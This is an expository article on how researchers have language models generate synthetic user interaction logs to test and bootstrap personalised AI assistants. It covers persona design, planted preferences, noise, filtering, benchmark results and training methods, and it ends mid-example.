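# Using Synthetic Interaction Logs from Language Models to Evaluate Personalised AI Assistants

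## What synthetic interaction logs are and why researchers use them

A personalised AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that adapts its answers to what it has learned about each user. It learns mostly from interaction logs, which record what a user asked, chose, corrected or rejected in past sessions. Researchers need such logs to test an assistant, but real ones are slow to collect and awkward to share. Many therefore use synthetic logs, which a language model writes.

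### From log to answer

The assistant's work divides into three steps. It infers preferences from the log, selects the ones that bear on the request in front of it, and adapts its answer to them. Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, put the last two steps into one formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

answer = M(P(x, A(Q(x), D, k)))

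The formula is read from the inside out. Q turns the user's request, x, into a search query. A, often a retrieval module, uses that query to find relevant items in D, the data held about this user, with k as an optional setting such as the number of items to fetch. P combines those items with the original request into a longer prompt, and the model M turns the prompt into an answer. D can be the raw log or something already distilled from it. Distilling the log is the inference step, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, write as an estimate of the user's preferences computed from D. That estimate shapes the assistant's plans and tool use as well as its wording. Each new session adds to D and changes the estimate, so the three steps form a loop.

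Suppose researchers have built an email and calendar assistant and want to know whether it helps people. They have 20 participants for one hour each. None has used the assistant before, so it has no past interactions to learn from, and the researchers have a language model write a six-week history. The model works from a description of a fictional project manager who takes no meetings before ten and writes briefly to colleagues but at length to clients. In the history, the manager keeps moving nine o'clock meetings and shortening drafts addressed to the team. A participant then asks the assistant to arrange a call with a client next week. A good assistant will have inferred all three habits from the history. It will apply the ones about mornings and clients, ignore the one about colleagues, and propose a time after ten in a full, courteous message.

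The description of the project manager is the persona. The ten o'clock rule is a planted preference, meaning that the researchers specified it in advance and had the model express it in the log. An inferred preference is any preference the assistant derives from the log, whether or not it was planted. If the model ended every email with a cheerful sign-off, the assistant might conclude that the user likes cheerfulness, even though the researchers never specified that preference. Inferred preferences can be wrong or out of date, so *HabitusMem* (2026) treats each one as a belief and stores how credible it is, where it applies and whether the user has since changed or withdrawn it.

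The profile is the stored summary of these inferences, together with facts about the user. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes a system in which the profile starts as a structured file of predefined but empty categories, which a language model fills in as the user talks. While the categories are empty, the assistant faces a cold start, meaning that it must serve a user about whom it has no history. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* by choosing good questions to ask the user. Filling the profile from a synthetic log is another option, but it is riskier because the preferences in the log are not those of a real person.

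### Neighbouring kinds of data

Researchers fix a synthetic log before the test begins, whereas a simulated user is a language model that plays the user during the test and chooses each action based on what the assistant has just done. Balog and Zhai's (2025) survey, *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, defines the goal of such simulation as an agent that can reproduce every action a specific user may take on a specific task with a specific system. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), for example, a system summarises an article, a model playing the user edits the summary to suit one of four audiences, and the system infers style preferences from the edits before writing the next summary. Two assistants tested this way end up with different histories because each receives edits to its own drafts, whereas a fixed log would give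 both the same history.

The distinction between fixed logs and live interaction isn't strict, though. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) produced the logs for *CUPID*, a benchmark of preference inference, by running a simulated user against a simulated assistant. The user model scored each reply from 1 to 10 and hinted at what was wrong until it could give a 10. The researchers then froze the transcripts. In *DolphinBench*, a benchmark from the memory-software company Mem0, Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) froze only the user's messages, because every assistant would reply differently, and had the assistant under test generate its own replies.

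A persona is a static description of a person. *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic* (2025) distinguishes it from an interactive agent that speaks as the person described. A persona also differs from a log because it leaves the assistant nothing to infer. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RealCompanion* that when a persona declares its traits in advance, a system can answer questions about the person by reading the declaration. (They use "persona" to mean an account of a real person's character inferred from that person's messages.) In a log, traits have to show in what the user does or mentions in passing. For example, an invented user in DolphinBench remarks in a January session, "still doing blue bottle if i'm out early enough". Much later, the same user says they are out early and asks for a small latte without naming a café. The assistant passes only if it orders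 from Blue Bottle.

Model-written survey answers are even less like interaction logs. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) has a model answer a questionnaire in the first person, one question at a time, with the previous three questions and answers repeated in the prompt. The resulting data contain stated opinions, for example about how often the respondent sees false information online, but no requests to an assistant or corrections of one.

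Researchers can also use real logs from other people. Behnam and colleagues released ten people's conversations with an AI companion, totalling 27,218 messages and spanning up to 120 days per person. Any preferences in these messages are real, but they would be the wrong ones for the 20 participants in the email study, who would be given someone else's history whether the log was synthetic or came from a real person. Some logs combine real and synthetic material. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI mental health support, builds its personas from chat histories that real people donated, then generates new messages in those people's style.

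### Three uses, three substitutions

Researchers often say they used synthetic logs "in place of participant data". The phrase covers at least three kinds of substitution, which differ greatly in how much of the participant's involvement they remove.

At one extreme, the log is test input for a benchmark with no participants. CUPID consists of 756 generated histories, each with eight earlier sessions and one new request, and the model under test must state the preference behind the request or write an answer that satisfies it. DolphinBench is closer to the email study. It follows three invented office workers through several years of messages and simulated apps, including email and calendar, with about 500,000 tokens (word fragments) of user messages for each worker and 200 tasks to complete afterwards. *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests agents that monitor applications over long periods,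 uses 100 personas to generate content for ten simulated apps, because an email client without emails or contacts would be unrealistic. Benchmarks like these replace the user's past and wishes with generated material. An automatic check or an LLM judge (a language model used as a scorer) usually replaces the user's verdict on the assistant. People are involved only in quality control, as when Kim and colleagues paid annotators to check that the simulated users had expressed their preferences.

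In the second use, called bootstrapping, synthetic logs supply an assistant's first profile or first round of training before any real feedback arrives, and people then use the assistant. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) uses this method for proactive assistants, which offer help without being asked, and has them learn from large numbers of interactions with generated personas. The log replaces only the participant's past. What participants click, reject and complain about during the session is real data, although they are reacting to an assistant shaped by someone else's invented habits.

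Researchers can also show synthetic logs to participants to prompt discussion. For *Exploring the Role of Interaction Data to Empower End-User Decision-Making*, Alves, Duarte and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people about software that would suggest interface changes based on how a person uses the interface. They showed printed mock-ups filled with synthetic usage data from two fictional people, Alex and Chris. The data were click maps and screen-time charts rather than conversations, but they likewise took the place of real users' records. To keep the material familiar, the researchers drew part of it from an app that each interviewee used often. The interviewees gave their own opinions, which Alves and colleagues accept may not match what people would do in practice. This mattered less to them because they were studying how people interpret data. Annotators who check generated logs also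 respond to synthetic material. In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), annotators see an invented user's profile beside a generated query and rate from 1 to 5 how well the two match.

The email study is an example of the second use, but its six-week history could serve the other two just as easily. The researchers could run a few hundred scored requests against it before any participants arrive, or give it to participants and ask them to treat it as their own. The results would mean quite different things depending on the use, and readers can't tell which one it was if a report of the study mentions only "synthetic logs".

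### Why not collect real histories?

Researchers use synthetic logs mostly to save time and money. If 20 people each had to use an assistant for six weeks before their first session, a study with 20 hours of sessions in total would need 120 participant-weeks of prior use. Asking people for histories they already have is quicker, but many recruits go unused. *Remembering Is Not Enough* asked paid participants for at least six months of chatbot conversations. Of 281 who met the criteria, the researchers screened 203 for valid donations and used 22. Asking for less works better. For *Promptile* (2026), a tool that helps people reuse their own prompts, each participant exported a chat history before a one-hour session. About a month's worth contained 192 prompts on average, with a range from 41 to 594. Researchers should probably consider this alternative to generation more often, but it requires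 participants to have a history with a comparable system already. A chat history would give the email assistant little information about calendars. Short studies are normal in this area. *PersonaMail* (2026), which tests an email-writing assistant that learns preferences, had 16 participants for about two hours each.

Privacy limits what data researchers can get and share. Behnam and colleagues note that the companies whose products produced such conversations keep them private, and they rewrote every message in their release to replace identifying details. In *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2025) faced the same obstacle when they tried to reproduce ten earlier studies of assistants, because many studies in the field do not release full logs. They responded by simulating the participants as well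 as the logs.

Researchers would have other reasons to use synthetic logs even if real logs were freely available. One is that they can choose what a generated history contains. Kim and colleagues made 252 cases where a user holds opposite preferences in two contexts, 252 where a user has changed their mind, and 252 plain ones. For *Fortunate Recall*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) wrote 516 questions about 40 personas so that every correct answer depends on whether a fact is still current. Finding that many clean examples in recorded conversations would take a very large archive.

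Planting a preference also gives researchers a known answer to test against. With real conversations, someone has to work out the answers afterwards, which takes considerable labour. At one stage, Behnam and colleagues' procedure matched 1,544 claims about users to things the users' messages referred to, and kept only 752 after checking the evidence. Planted answers can still be wrong. Kim and colleagues had to revise about 9% of their cases by hand after annotators checked them, and Rathi and colleagues cite an audit of LoCoMo, an older benchmark built on generated conversations, that found wrong answers for 99 of 1,540 questions. To address this, Rathi and colleagues run every task twice with the relevant messages and twice without, and keep it only if the assistant passes both times with them and fails both times without them. This shows that the messages contain the answer and that the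 assistant needs them, but not whether a real person would want that answer.

### Testing and training make different demands

Balog and Zhai set different requirements for synthetic logs used to evaluate a system and those used to train one. For evaluation, they consider it crucial that the simulation be interpretable, so that a researcher can see why the simulated user acted as it did and change one characteristic, such as patience, while holding the rest constant. Otherwise, it is hard to say which real users would produce similar results. They relax this requirement for training data, because its usefulness often depends more on how closely its distribution resembles that of real data. A simulator whose workings nobody can inspect may therefore be good enough, though they add that an interpretable one still gives more control over the training data it produces.

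They also argue that a simulation can be useful without being perfect. They cite search engines, where incomplete relevance judgments tend to leave the ranking of competing systems mostly unchanged. This is more reassuring for comparing two assistants than for judging whether either is good.

CUPID uses its synthetic histories for evaluation. They may contain more reversals and contradictions than any real user's would, but the researchers know where each one is. The log in the email study fills the assistant's profile and is also used for evaluation, because the researchers measure the assistant's performance in the same hour. The ten o'clock rule is very easy to interpret, but if 15 of the 20 participants like early meetings, the assistant starts out wrong for those 15.

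## How a language model is made to write a user's history

If the researchers in the email study asked for the six-week history in a single prompt that described the project manager and listed the three habits, the log would probably state the habits outright. Kim and colleagues had this problem while building CUPID, because the model that wrote their users' requests kept mentioning the planted preference, which left nothing to infer. They fixed it by having the model write each request first with the preference and then without it, and using the second version.

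Published pipelines contain many fixes of this kind across six steps. Researchers write a persona, specify preferences and the contexts where they apply, plan the sessions, generate the turns, add noise and irrelevant traffic, and filter the result. Besides CUPID, three pipelines from 2026 show the main choices. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* describes PersonaGym, the generator that produced PersonaAtlas, a dataset of about 2,000 personas and more than 10,000 conversations. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents IBA-Bench, which has 6,962 tasks in which an assistant must write something or fill in the details of an order or booking. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) generates browsing histories instead of conversations, to test assistants that operate websites.

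| Pipeline | What the log contains | What the researchers plant | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID, Kim and colleagues | Chats about work tasks | A detailed requirement that applies to one person, place or tool | Complaints about drafts that miss it |
| PersonaAtlas, made with PersonaGym | Chats that start from public question sets | Traits and answer-format rules | The wording of some requests, and follow-up corrections |
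| IBA-Bench, Song and colleagues | Task chats buried in small talk | Values on set dimensions, some of which change over time | Short orders to revise a draft |
| PersonaTrail, Yang and colleagues | Clicks and typed text on live websites | One fixed taste per dimension on each site | Category clicks and filters |

### The persona and its preferences

CUPID and PersonaTrail both start from PersonaHub, a public collection of a billion short descriptions of people. Kim and colleagues found that a few occupations dominated it, so they picked 115 occupation words by hand and sampled across them. They added a career level, two personality traits, two personal values and a decision-making style to each description, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet expand it into six sentences. Some repetition remained, and of the five personas they print as examples, two have the first name Marcus and two have the surname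 Chen.

PersonaGym builds a persona by picking a value from a menu for each feature, such as age band, attitude to risk or preferred answer length. Each menu includes "others", which prompts a language model to invent a new value. The generator then hides a random subset of the features from the model that plays the user, because a real history never shows everything about a person. Menus cover unusual combinations well, but some of those combinations are hard to believe. One published persona is over 60, a beginner with technology and new to AI, yet prefers code in Rust. Kim and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they assigned types of context and preference to their personas. They let the model choose, because its choices fitted together better, and accepted that some types would come up more often than others.

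Song and colleagues use 400 seed personas and write each as p = (B, T, E, R), where B is background, T is personality traits, E is a passing state such as stress, and R is the person's current role. B and T stay fairly stable, while E and R can change and contradict earlier behaviour. In their example, a user who has always liked spicy food has a wisdom tooth removed and later asks the assistant to order dinner. The assistant should order soft food, even though the user doesn't mention the tooth in the request.

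For each CUPID persona, the model then writes eight context factors (people, places, tools or activities that affect what the user wants) and attaches a preference to each. It invents a short backstory before each one, which makes the preferences more specific. It writes all eight in one go so that they are consistent. The last two must be similar factors with opposite preferences. For example, one persona, a chemistry teacher, wants slides for the regular class to put visuals first and slides for the advanced class to put written explanations first.

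Song and colleagues instead draw on 262 preference dimensions with mutually exclusive values. For example, a user may want diary entries of either 50 to 150 words or more than 300. Some values describe a change, such as from wanting a fixed diary template to writing freely. In PersonaTrail, an AI agent explores each website to find what visitors can filter or browse by, so that users are assigned only preferences they can express on that site. The first value the agent picks for a user on a site goes into a registry, and later sessions must reuse it.

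These formats limit what researchers can plant. Suppose the team in the email study wants to give its invented project manager the rule "no meetings before 10, except with the manager". CUPID allows one context factor per session, so the rule would become two contrasting preferences, one for no meetings before 10 with the project team and one for meetings at any hour with her own manager. IBA-Bench could hold the rule only if someone wrote all of it as a single value. PersonaTrail couldn't hold it, because its registry allows one value per dimension and would treat the exception as a conflict.

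### One preference, three log entries

Dana's rule can appear in the log more or less openly. These entries come from different weeks of her history:

- Week 1. Dana writes to the assistant: "Nothing before ten in my calendar, please. Ruth is the exception, she can have any slot she wants."
- Week 3. The assistant proposes 9.15 for a call with a supplier. Dana answers: "Quarter past nine? You'd be sending them a coffee cup with a person attached. I only do that for Ruth."
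- Week 5. Dana moves a design review from 9.00 to 10.30, declines a 9.30 invitation from finance and suggests 11.00, and accepts an 8.45 meeting with Ruth. She gives no reasons.

An assistant can copy the week 1 entry straight into its profile. The week 3 entry makes the exception clear but leaves out the cut-off time. The week 5 entry fits many rules. The cut-off could be any time after 9.30 and up to 10.30, and Dana might have accepted Ruth's meeting because it was short or because only two people were attending. To rule these readings out, the researchers would have to add events, such as a ten o'clock meeting with a colleague that Dana accepts and an early one-to-one with someone else that she moves. A log that states the preference less explicitly therefore has to be longer for an assistant to be able to infer it.

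In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how models' answers change with how openly a user expresses a preference. They wrote each preference into conversations in four ways: as a direct statement, as a mention in a conversation about something else, through style alone (a metaphor or rhetorical question, with no word like "prefer"), and as experiences that the user reports over several sessions. The week 1 entry is a direct statement, and the week 3 entry is mostly stylistic. The week 5 entry is harder than anything on their scale because Dana never comments on her meetings. Guo and colleagues tested seven models and found that the quality of open-ended answers fell as the preferences became less explicit, most steeply for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. They suggest that the other models made little use of preferences in free-form answers to begin with, so the way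 a preference was expressed hardly affected those answers.

Published logs often reveal preferences more openly than their descriptions suggest. In one history quoted in the PersonaGym paper, the user tells the assistant "I'm risk-averse", which is nearly the wording of the persona field. The IBA-Bench prompt forbids users to state a preference explicitly, but it also requires every preference to appear "explicitly and concretely" somewhere in the dialogue. Both rules can be met only if the preference appears in the assistant's final draft and not in the user's words. PersonaTrail users never state a taste, but they may click on a category called "Mystery", which puts the word for their preference in the log.

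### Planning the sessions and generating the turns

Kim and colleagues plan every session before generating any dialogue, to keep the events in a sensible order. Their template has 13 sessions. The last one contains the request that the model under test must handle, which involves a chosen context factor, such as the weekly team meeting. Four earlier sessions at random positions involve the same factor. The first two express the original preference and the other two express its opposite. Two more sessions involve the contrasting factor, and the remaining six are about other things. The researchers get three cases from each persona (plain, contrasting and changed-mind) by removing a different set of four sessions for each case.

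Real users could not follow a template like this. Kim and colleagues say they chose synthetic data partly for the control that a template gives, and also to make sure that the log revealed each preference. They accept that the data may not fully represent how real users behave.

GPT-4o plays the user and Llama 3.1 8B plays the assistant. Only GPT-4o is given the persona, the preference and a checklist of the preference's parts, and each of its messages hints at only some of those parts. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose a small model as the assistant because a weaker assistant needs more correction and so draws out more hints. The log therefore records a user correcting a rather poor assistant. A user with a better one would complain less and leave less evidence of their preferences.

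IBA-Bench needs only one model, GPT-5.1, which writes both sides of a conversation at once. GPT-5.1 is instructed to write the assistant's side as if the assistant had no access to the user's hidden preferences. The user first states only the task, gets a full draft, and then reveals one to three preferences per turn. The user must give direct orders, and the prompt bans polite openings such as "Could you". This method is simpler, but GPT-5.1 has access to the right answer when it invents the assistant's mistakes, whereas the mistakes in CUPID are real.

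PersonaGym takes its opening questions from public datasets of chat, maths, coding and science problems. With probability 0.5, the user model rewrites the question in the persona's style, and otherwise leaves it alone. If every request carried the user's style, an assistant could learn to rely on the opening message and ignore later corrections. The conversation continues until the user model is satisfied or reaches a turn limit. A follow-up marks the preceding answer as a failure, and an ending without one marks it as a success. Real people also stop when they give up, so this label is less reliable outside the simulation. The average conversation takes about 17,700 generated tokens, or roughly 25 cents at GPT-5.2 prices. (The paper labels this a price per token, which would put one conversation above $4,000.)

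In PersonaTrail, an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B carries out five to eight tasks on a real website for each planted taste, for example finding a different mystery novel each time. It keeps a list of items it has already found so that it doesn't return to the same popular ones. The clicks and pages are recorded from the site, but the timestamps are invented, with 3 to 15 seconds between actions.

### Noise and irrelevant traffic

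Dana's log would be unrealistically tidy if every message concerned the three planted habits and was perfectly spelled. To make the wording less tidy, PersonaGym uses a third model, called the Distractor, which works at three levels. The mildest changes only the surface, so Dana might write "can u move teh 9am". The next removes information, as in "move it like last time". The strongest makes the meaning uncertain or contradictory, as in "make it later but keep it first thing".

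Other pipelines pad the history with filler. In IBA-Bench, only about one turn in 100 bears on the task. The rest is small talk about hobbies, moods and daily life, which the model writes from the persona and is strictly forbidden to mix with tasks of any kind. The useful conversations are all about tasks, so they differ from the filler in form as well as content, which probably makes them easier to find than one would expect from the ratio.

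Guo and colleagues kept about 1,000 turns of impersonal conversation as filler that they could insert into any user's history. Scores fell as they added more of it. When they held the total at about 142,000 tokens and moved most of the filler to the end of the history, scores fell further because the useful sessions were then far from the final question.

Much of the noise in PersonaTrail comes from the websites themselves. Yang and colleagues tried to recover each planted preference by taking the most frequent interaction in a user's history. This worked for only 6.9% of requests that involved one site, because the most common interactions were with search buttons, cookie banners and menus. Qwen3.6-27B, reading the same text, identified the right preference 61.9% of the time. Limiting the frequency method to the relevant sessions and the right type of preference raised its accuracy to 86.0%,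 so most of the difficulty lies in finding the evidence.

Nearly all the rates in this step are guesses, though researchers with access to real logs can set them from data. PersonaGym, for example, rewrites half of the opening questions, although nobody had first measured how often real users mention a preference.

### Filtering the result

The four pipelines check different things. For CUPID, a language model picked out the messages that might express each preference, and a preference passed if either of two annotators saw it in those messages. The annotators also rated the realism of the final requests at 4.08 out of 5 on average, but this rating doesn't cover the dialogues. In those, users always end with a satisfied message once the assistant gets everything right. Kim and colleagues admit that real conversations often differ, but they kept the closing message because it helped ensure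 that every part of the preference came up at least once.

For PersonaAtlas, annotators gave the messages an average of 4.54 out of 5 for fitting the profile and 4.94 for the plausibility of the added noise. The plausibility rating is a weak test because it means only that a person might have written each message, which would still be true if the dataset contained ten times too many typos. Annotators also agreed with the success and failure labels in 89% of cases.

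Song and colleagues had two people judge 200 of the 6,962 IBA-Bench tasks for reasonableness, coherence and consistency with the persona. Their headline figure of 80.2% is how often the two annotators agreed, not the share of tasks that passed. Agreement on reasonableness was only 73.2%. After this check, Song and colleagues refined the prompts and revised about 10% of the benchmark.

PersonaTrail has the most thorough filter. A language model discards any session where the actions don't match the planted taste, the agent failed to finish, or the taste never becomes visible. The researchers then read all the remaining sessions. They also compared their sessions with 443,652 real ones from online shoppers, after removing one-click visits from the real data. The synthetic sessions had a median of 9 events, compared with 8 in the real ones, and 73.4% returned to a page already seen, compared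 with 71.1% of the real ones. This is good evidence that the sessions have a realistic shape, but the comparison doesn't test whether the tastes are realistic. The other checks compare a log only with its own specification or with an annotator's judgement of plausibility. A separate test is needed to determine whether a task can be solved without the history.

### How well assistants read these histories

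In August 2025, Kim and colleagues reported results for ten models on CUPID. They split each planted preference and the model's inference into parts, then compared the two lists. Precision is the share of inferred parts that match the planted preference, and recall is the share of planted parts that the model found, with half a point for a partial match. If an assistant inferred that Dana avoids meetings before ten and likes video calls, only the first part would be correct, and it would have missed the exception for Ruth, so precision and recall would both be 50%.

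Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall. Given only the relevant sessions, it reached 69.6% and 84.5%, so much of the difficulty was in finding those sessions. Models had little trouble applying a preference once they had it. DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 7.68 out of 10 when it had to infer the preference from the history, and 9.66 when the researchers supplied it.

One of the CUPID results seems to depend heavily on the session template. Kim and colleagues expected users who change their minds to be the hardest cases, but eight of the ten models did best on them. The models favoured recent sessions, and the template always places the new preference in the later two of the four relevant sessions, whereas the plain cases keep the earlier two. The result might have been the opposite if users had changed their minds early on or gone back to the old preference.

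Yang and colleagues published the PersonaTrail results in July 2026. A task counted as a success only if the agent visited the right site, did what the user asked and applied the preference planted in the user's history. Without the history, none of the six models succeeded on more than 2% of these tasks. With the researchers' memory system, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 62.7% on tasks involving one site. On tasks that spanned two or three sites, the best result was 26.4%, from GPT-5.4-mini.

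IBA-Bench scores an assistant by the average share of planted requirements that its output meets. In results from August 2026, GPT-5-mini scored 70.1 and GPT-5.1 scored 69.2 with ordinary retrieval. The researchers' agent, which searches the history from several angles and plans before it answers, raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 66.9 to 81.9. The same model scored 62.9 inside Claude Code, a general-purpose agent. Models were better at answering questions about a user's preferences than at following them. In one case, both DeepSeek-V3.2 and the researchers' agent built on it wrote a diet plan with three meals a day for a user who had switched to four.

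All these models are weaker than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, so the scores are more useful for comparing conditions within a study than for judging what assistants can do now.

### Training on the logs

*Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* uses PersonaAtlas as a test and also as training data for PPOpt, a small language model that sits between the user and an assistant. PPOpt reads the user's history, writes a profile, and then rewrites the new request to include what the profile implies. If Dana typed "set up a call with the supplier", PPOpt might add "after ten". The assistant stays unchanged, so the method also works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

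Training has two stages. PPOpt first imitates profiles and rewritten requests produced by GPT-5.2, mainly to learn the format. It then learns by trial and error from a reward with two parts:

reward = λ₁ × (profile score) + λ₂ × (task score)

The profile score measures how closely the inferred profile matches the persona. The task score is 1 if the rewritten request leads to a better answer than the original request, and 0 otherwise. An LLM judge gives both scores, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set their relative importance. The profile score depends on synthetic data, because only an invented user has a fully known persona. It also seems necessary, since without it the second stage gave uneven gains and left some versions of PPOpt worse than imitation alone.

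In results from February 2026, with Llama 3.3 70B as the assistant, PPOpt raised the personalisation score from 5.41 to 7.20 out of 10 but lowered task completion from 8.48 to 8.26. Pasting the whole history into the prompt, which needs no training, gave 6.94 for personalisation and 7.89 for task completion. So most of the gain in personalisation comes from having the history at all, and PPOpt's clearer advantage is that it reduces task completion less.

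The paper also reports a gain from 5.49 to between 7.10 and 7.35 on what it calls a real-world test set. PersonaGym generated those conversations too. Ninety-nine people then edited the user's messages to sound more natural, following profiles that the researchers gave them, but did not change the assistant's replies. The test shows that PPOpt can handle human wording, but the users' preferences were still invented, and nobody asked the editors whether the assistant's answers suited them.

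## Starting an assistant's personalisation from synthetic logs

Researchers bootstrap an assistant from synthetic logs in two ways. In single-profile bootstrapping, they fill one user's profile from one invented history. The email assistant would start with Dana's ten o'clock rule already stored for each participant. In population bootstrapping, they train the assistant on many invented users so that it learns which kinds of preference people have and how they express them. This assistant would start with no rule about mornings, but it should need fewer moved meetings to infer one.

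An assistant trained on a population starts with fewer assumptions about its user than one built from an invented profile, so fewer can be wrong, but it must learn more about that user.

PPOpt, the prompt rewriter trained on PersonaAtlas, is an example of population bootstrapping. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) also uses this method, training a model on more than a million synthetic preferences to predict what a new user will like from a few of their choices. The model's answers beat those of an unpersonalised model 87% of the time with synthetic users and 70% with real people. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* describes population bootstrapping in more detail and uses a simulator called GIDEA.

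### GIDEA and the ten earlier studies

Xuan and colleagues built GIDEA to simulate whole studies of assistants. Researchers enter the study's procedure, its questionnaires and the rules for the assistant's behaviour. GPT-4o then writes each simulated participant a background, a timed schedule for the day and details of each activity. Separate instances of GPT-4o play the assistant and the participant. They share the conversation but not their reasoning, so the assistant can't use an intention the participant hasn't mentioned. The simulated participant also answers the original study's questionnaires and interview questions.

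Xuan and colleagues did not have full logs from the ten earlier studies, so they compared the studies' conclusions with those from the simulation. For each of 25 research questions, GPT-4o summarised the original answer and the simulated one. The researchers turned both summaries into vectors and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The average was 0.88, which is hard to interpret because two answers to the same question, summarised by the same model with the same prompt, share a subject and much of their wording. They would probably score well even if one answer was that users liked interruptions and the other was that they didn't.

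The comparisons of behaviour are more informative. In one study, real and simulated participants ranked nine situations in which a voice assistant speaks up unasked. Both groups ranked an emergency alert as the most useful. But real participants ranked stepping in to clear up a disagreement as the most invasive, while simulated participants ranked it sixth. In a study of smart speakers, simulated participants agreed to talk extremely often while sleeping or washing, and too rarely while resting or doing chores. In several studies, simulated participants responded to the assistant more often than real people did. Xuan and colleagues think this is because the simulation leaves out mood, mental load and social hesitation, and they warn that it may overestimate how willing people are to engage.

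### Training on 1,000 invented users

The same group then used GIDEA to produce training data for a proactive assistant. For *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, they sampled 1,000 adults from Nemotron-Personas-USA, a public collection of personas based on US census statistics, and had GPT-4.1 write a week's schedule for each. Wherever an assistant might step in, GIDEA proposed an action, and the simulated user judged it, explained why, and wrote the response they would have preferred. One persona, a 52-year-old human resources worker, wanted reminders only once he was out of the shower and nearly ready. Each persona also summarised which of the assistant's actions had helped or disturbed them, and later prompts included this summary to keep reactions consistent through the week.

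This produced about 100,000 training examples, each labelled with one or more of five preference categories:

- Scheduling: when the assistant may interrupt, such as announcing deliveries only after 6 pm on weekdays.
- Domain priorities: what matters more to the user, such as saving energy over convenience.
- Autonomy: what the assistant may do alone, such as asking before it spends more than $50.
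- Communication style: tone and detail, such as brief replies without explanations.
- Context: how behaviour should change with the surroundings, such as different lighting in the bedroom and the living room.

The simulated weeks contain far too much work and too little travel. Work and productivity made up 24.0% of activities, compared with 6.5% in the American Time Use Survey after the researchers reweighted it to match the personas. Travel made up 8.0%, compared with 17.4% in the survey. Five raters checked 600 of the examples and judged 67.4% usable, 24.9% borderline and 7.7% unusable. They gave their lowest average score, 3.21 out of 5, for diversity.

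The assistant is Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough for a phone. During population training, it learned to recognise which categories mattered in a situation as well as to write a response. The researchers then froze its weights and used activation steering to adapt it to each user. Steering changes the values inside the network while it generates an answer. When a user rejects or ignores a suggestion, or rates it poorly, the system pairs the failed response with the user's comment on what the assistant should have done. For each preference category k, it computes

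vₖ = average activation for preferred text − average activation for rejected text

and adds these directions to the network's current activations, h:

h′ = h + Σ αₖvₖ

The strength αₖ grows with repeated complaints about category k, up to a limit, and fades when no new feedback supports it. None of this requires retraining or sending the user's log to a server.

In simulation, most of the improvement came from population training. The untuned model chose correctly between speaking and staying silent at 14.0% of possible moments, and the trained model at 81.7%. A coin toss would have scored 50%, so the untuned model did much worse than chance, and part of the gain probably came from correcting a bad default. Adding steering raised the figure to 87.5%, but in situations held out of the training data, the gain from steering over population training alone was not statistically significant.

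Adding personas helped most between 10 and 100, and timing got slightly worse between 100 and 1,000. The researchers suspect that the extra personas mostly repeated preferences already in the data. The results also depended heavily on which model simulated the user. When Claude Sonnet 4 simulated the user instead of GPT-4.1, which had generated the training data, the timing score fell from 87.5% to 54.6%.

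### What the two human studies show

In the detection study, 34 participants each judged 10 of 40 storyboard pairs. Both storyboards in a pair showed the same everyday situation, one with the personalised assistant's response and the other with a non-personalised assistant's. Participants picked the response that felt more appropriate. They chose the personalised one 62% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

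The participants never saw the personas, and the assistant had learned nothing about the participants. A response tailored to a persona could therefore win only if the participant happened to share the persona's taste or the response was better for almost anyone. The participants' explanations fit the second possibility fairly well. They rejected suggestions that came too early, came too late or interrupted them, and they liked the assistant to ask before acting. The 62% suggests that training on invented users taught the assistant to behave in some ways that real people like. It doesn't show that the assistant can tailor its answers to an individual, and it might understate that ability, since a perfect answer for the persona could be a poor one for the participant. To test that ability, the researchers would have to personalise the assistant to the participants, or describe the persona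 to them and check that they had understood it.

The 62% figure is also imprecise. If all 340 choices were independent, the standard error would be 2.7 percentage points and 62% would be well above chance. If each person's ten choices all reflected a single taste, there would be only 34 independent observations, the standard error would be 8.6 points, and 62% could easily be luck. The researchers take the cautious view, calculating that 34 people are about enough to detect a true rate of 74% and presenting the 62% as descriptive.

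The same 34 people then took part in an adaptation study, in which each saw ten situations and gave feedback after every response. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an assistant that adapted after each round, one that kept fixed population-average settings, or one that alternated between the two. They hid the study's purpose by telling participants that the assistants had different "pre-configured assistant personalities". The adaptive assistant received the highest average ratings for trust, comfort, satisfaction and perceived adaptation, and the alternating assistant's ratings generally fell between those of the other two. With only 11 or 12 people per group, these differences are descriptive too.

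This second study is better evidence of personalisation, because the assistant responded to the participants' own preferences. But it tests steering with real feedback. No group used an assistant without the synthetic training, so we can't tell from the ratings whether that training gave the assistant a better start.

### Building a single profile

In *PowerLens*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) built profiles for one invented user at a time. Their assistant saves a phone's battery by adjusting 18 settings, such as screen brightness, and learns from the changes the user reverses. The five invented users were a commuter, a professional, a traveller, a student who accepts most savings, and a power user who wants a bright, fast screen.

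For each of them, the assistant started with an empty memory and ran through a simulated week in which the user's overrides gradually became rules. The first time the user restores a setting, the assistant stores a candidate rule with a confidence of 0.5. Confidence then shrinks by 7% a day and gains 0.2 on each day that the user makes the same change again:

- Day 1: 0.5
- Day 2: 0.5 × 0.93 + 0.2 = 0.665
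- Day 3: 0.665 × 0.93 + 0.2 = 0.818

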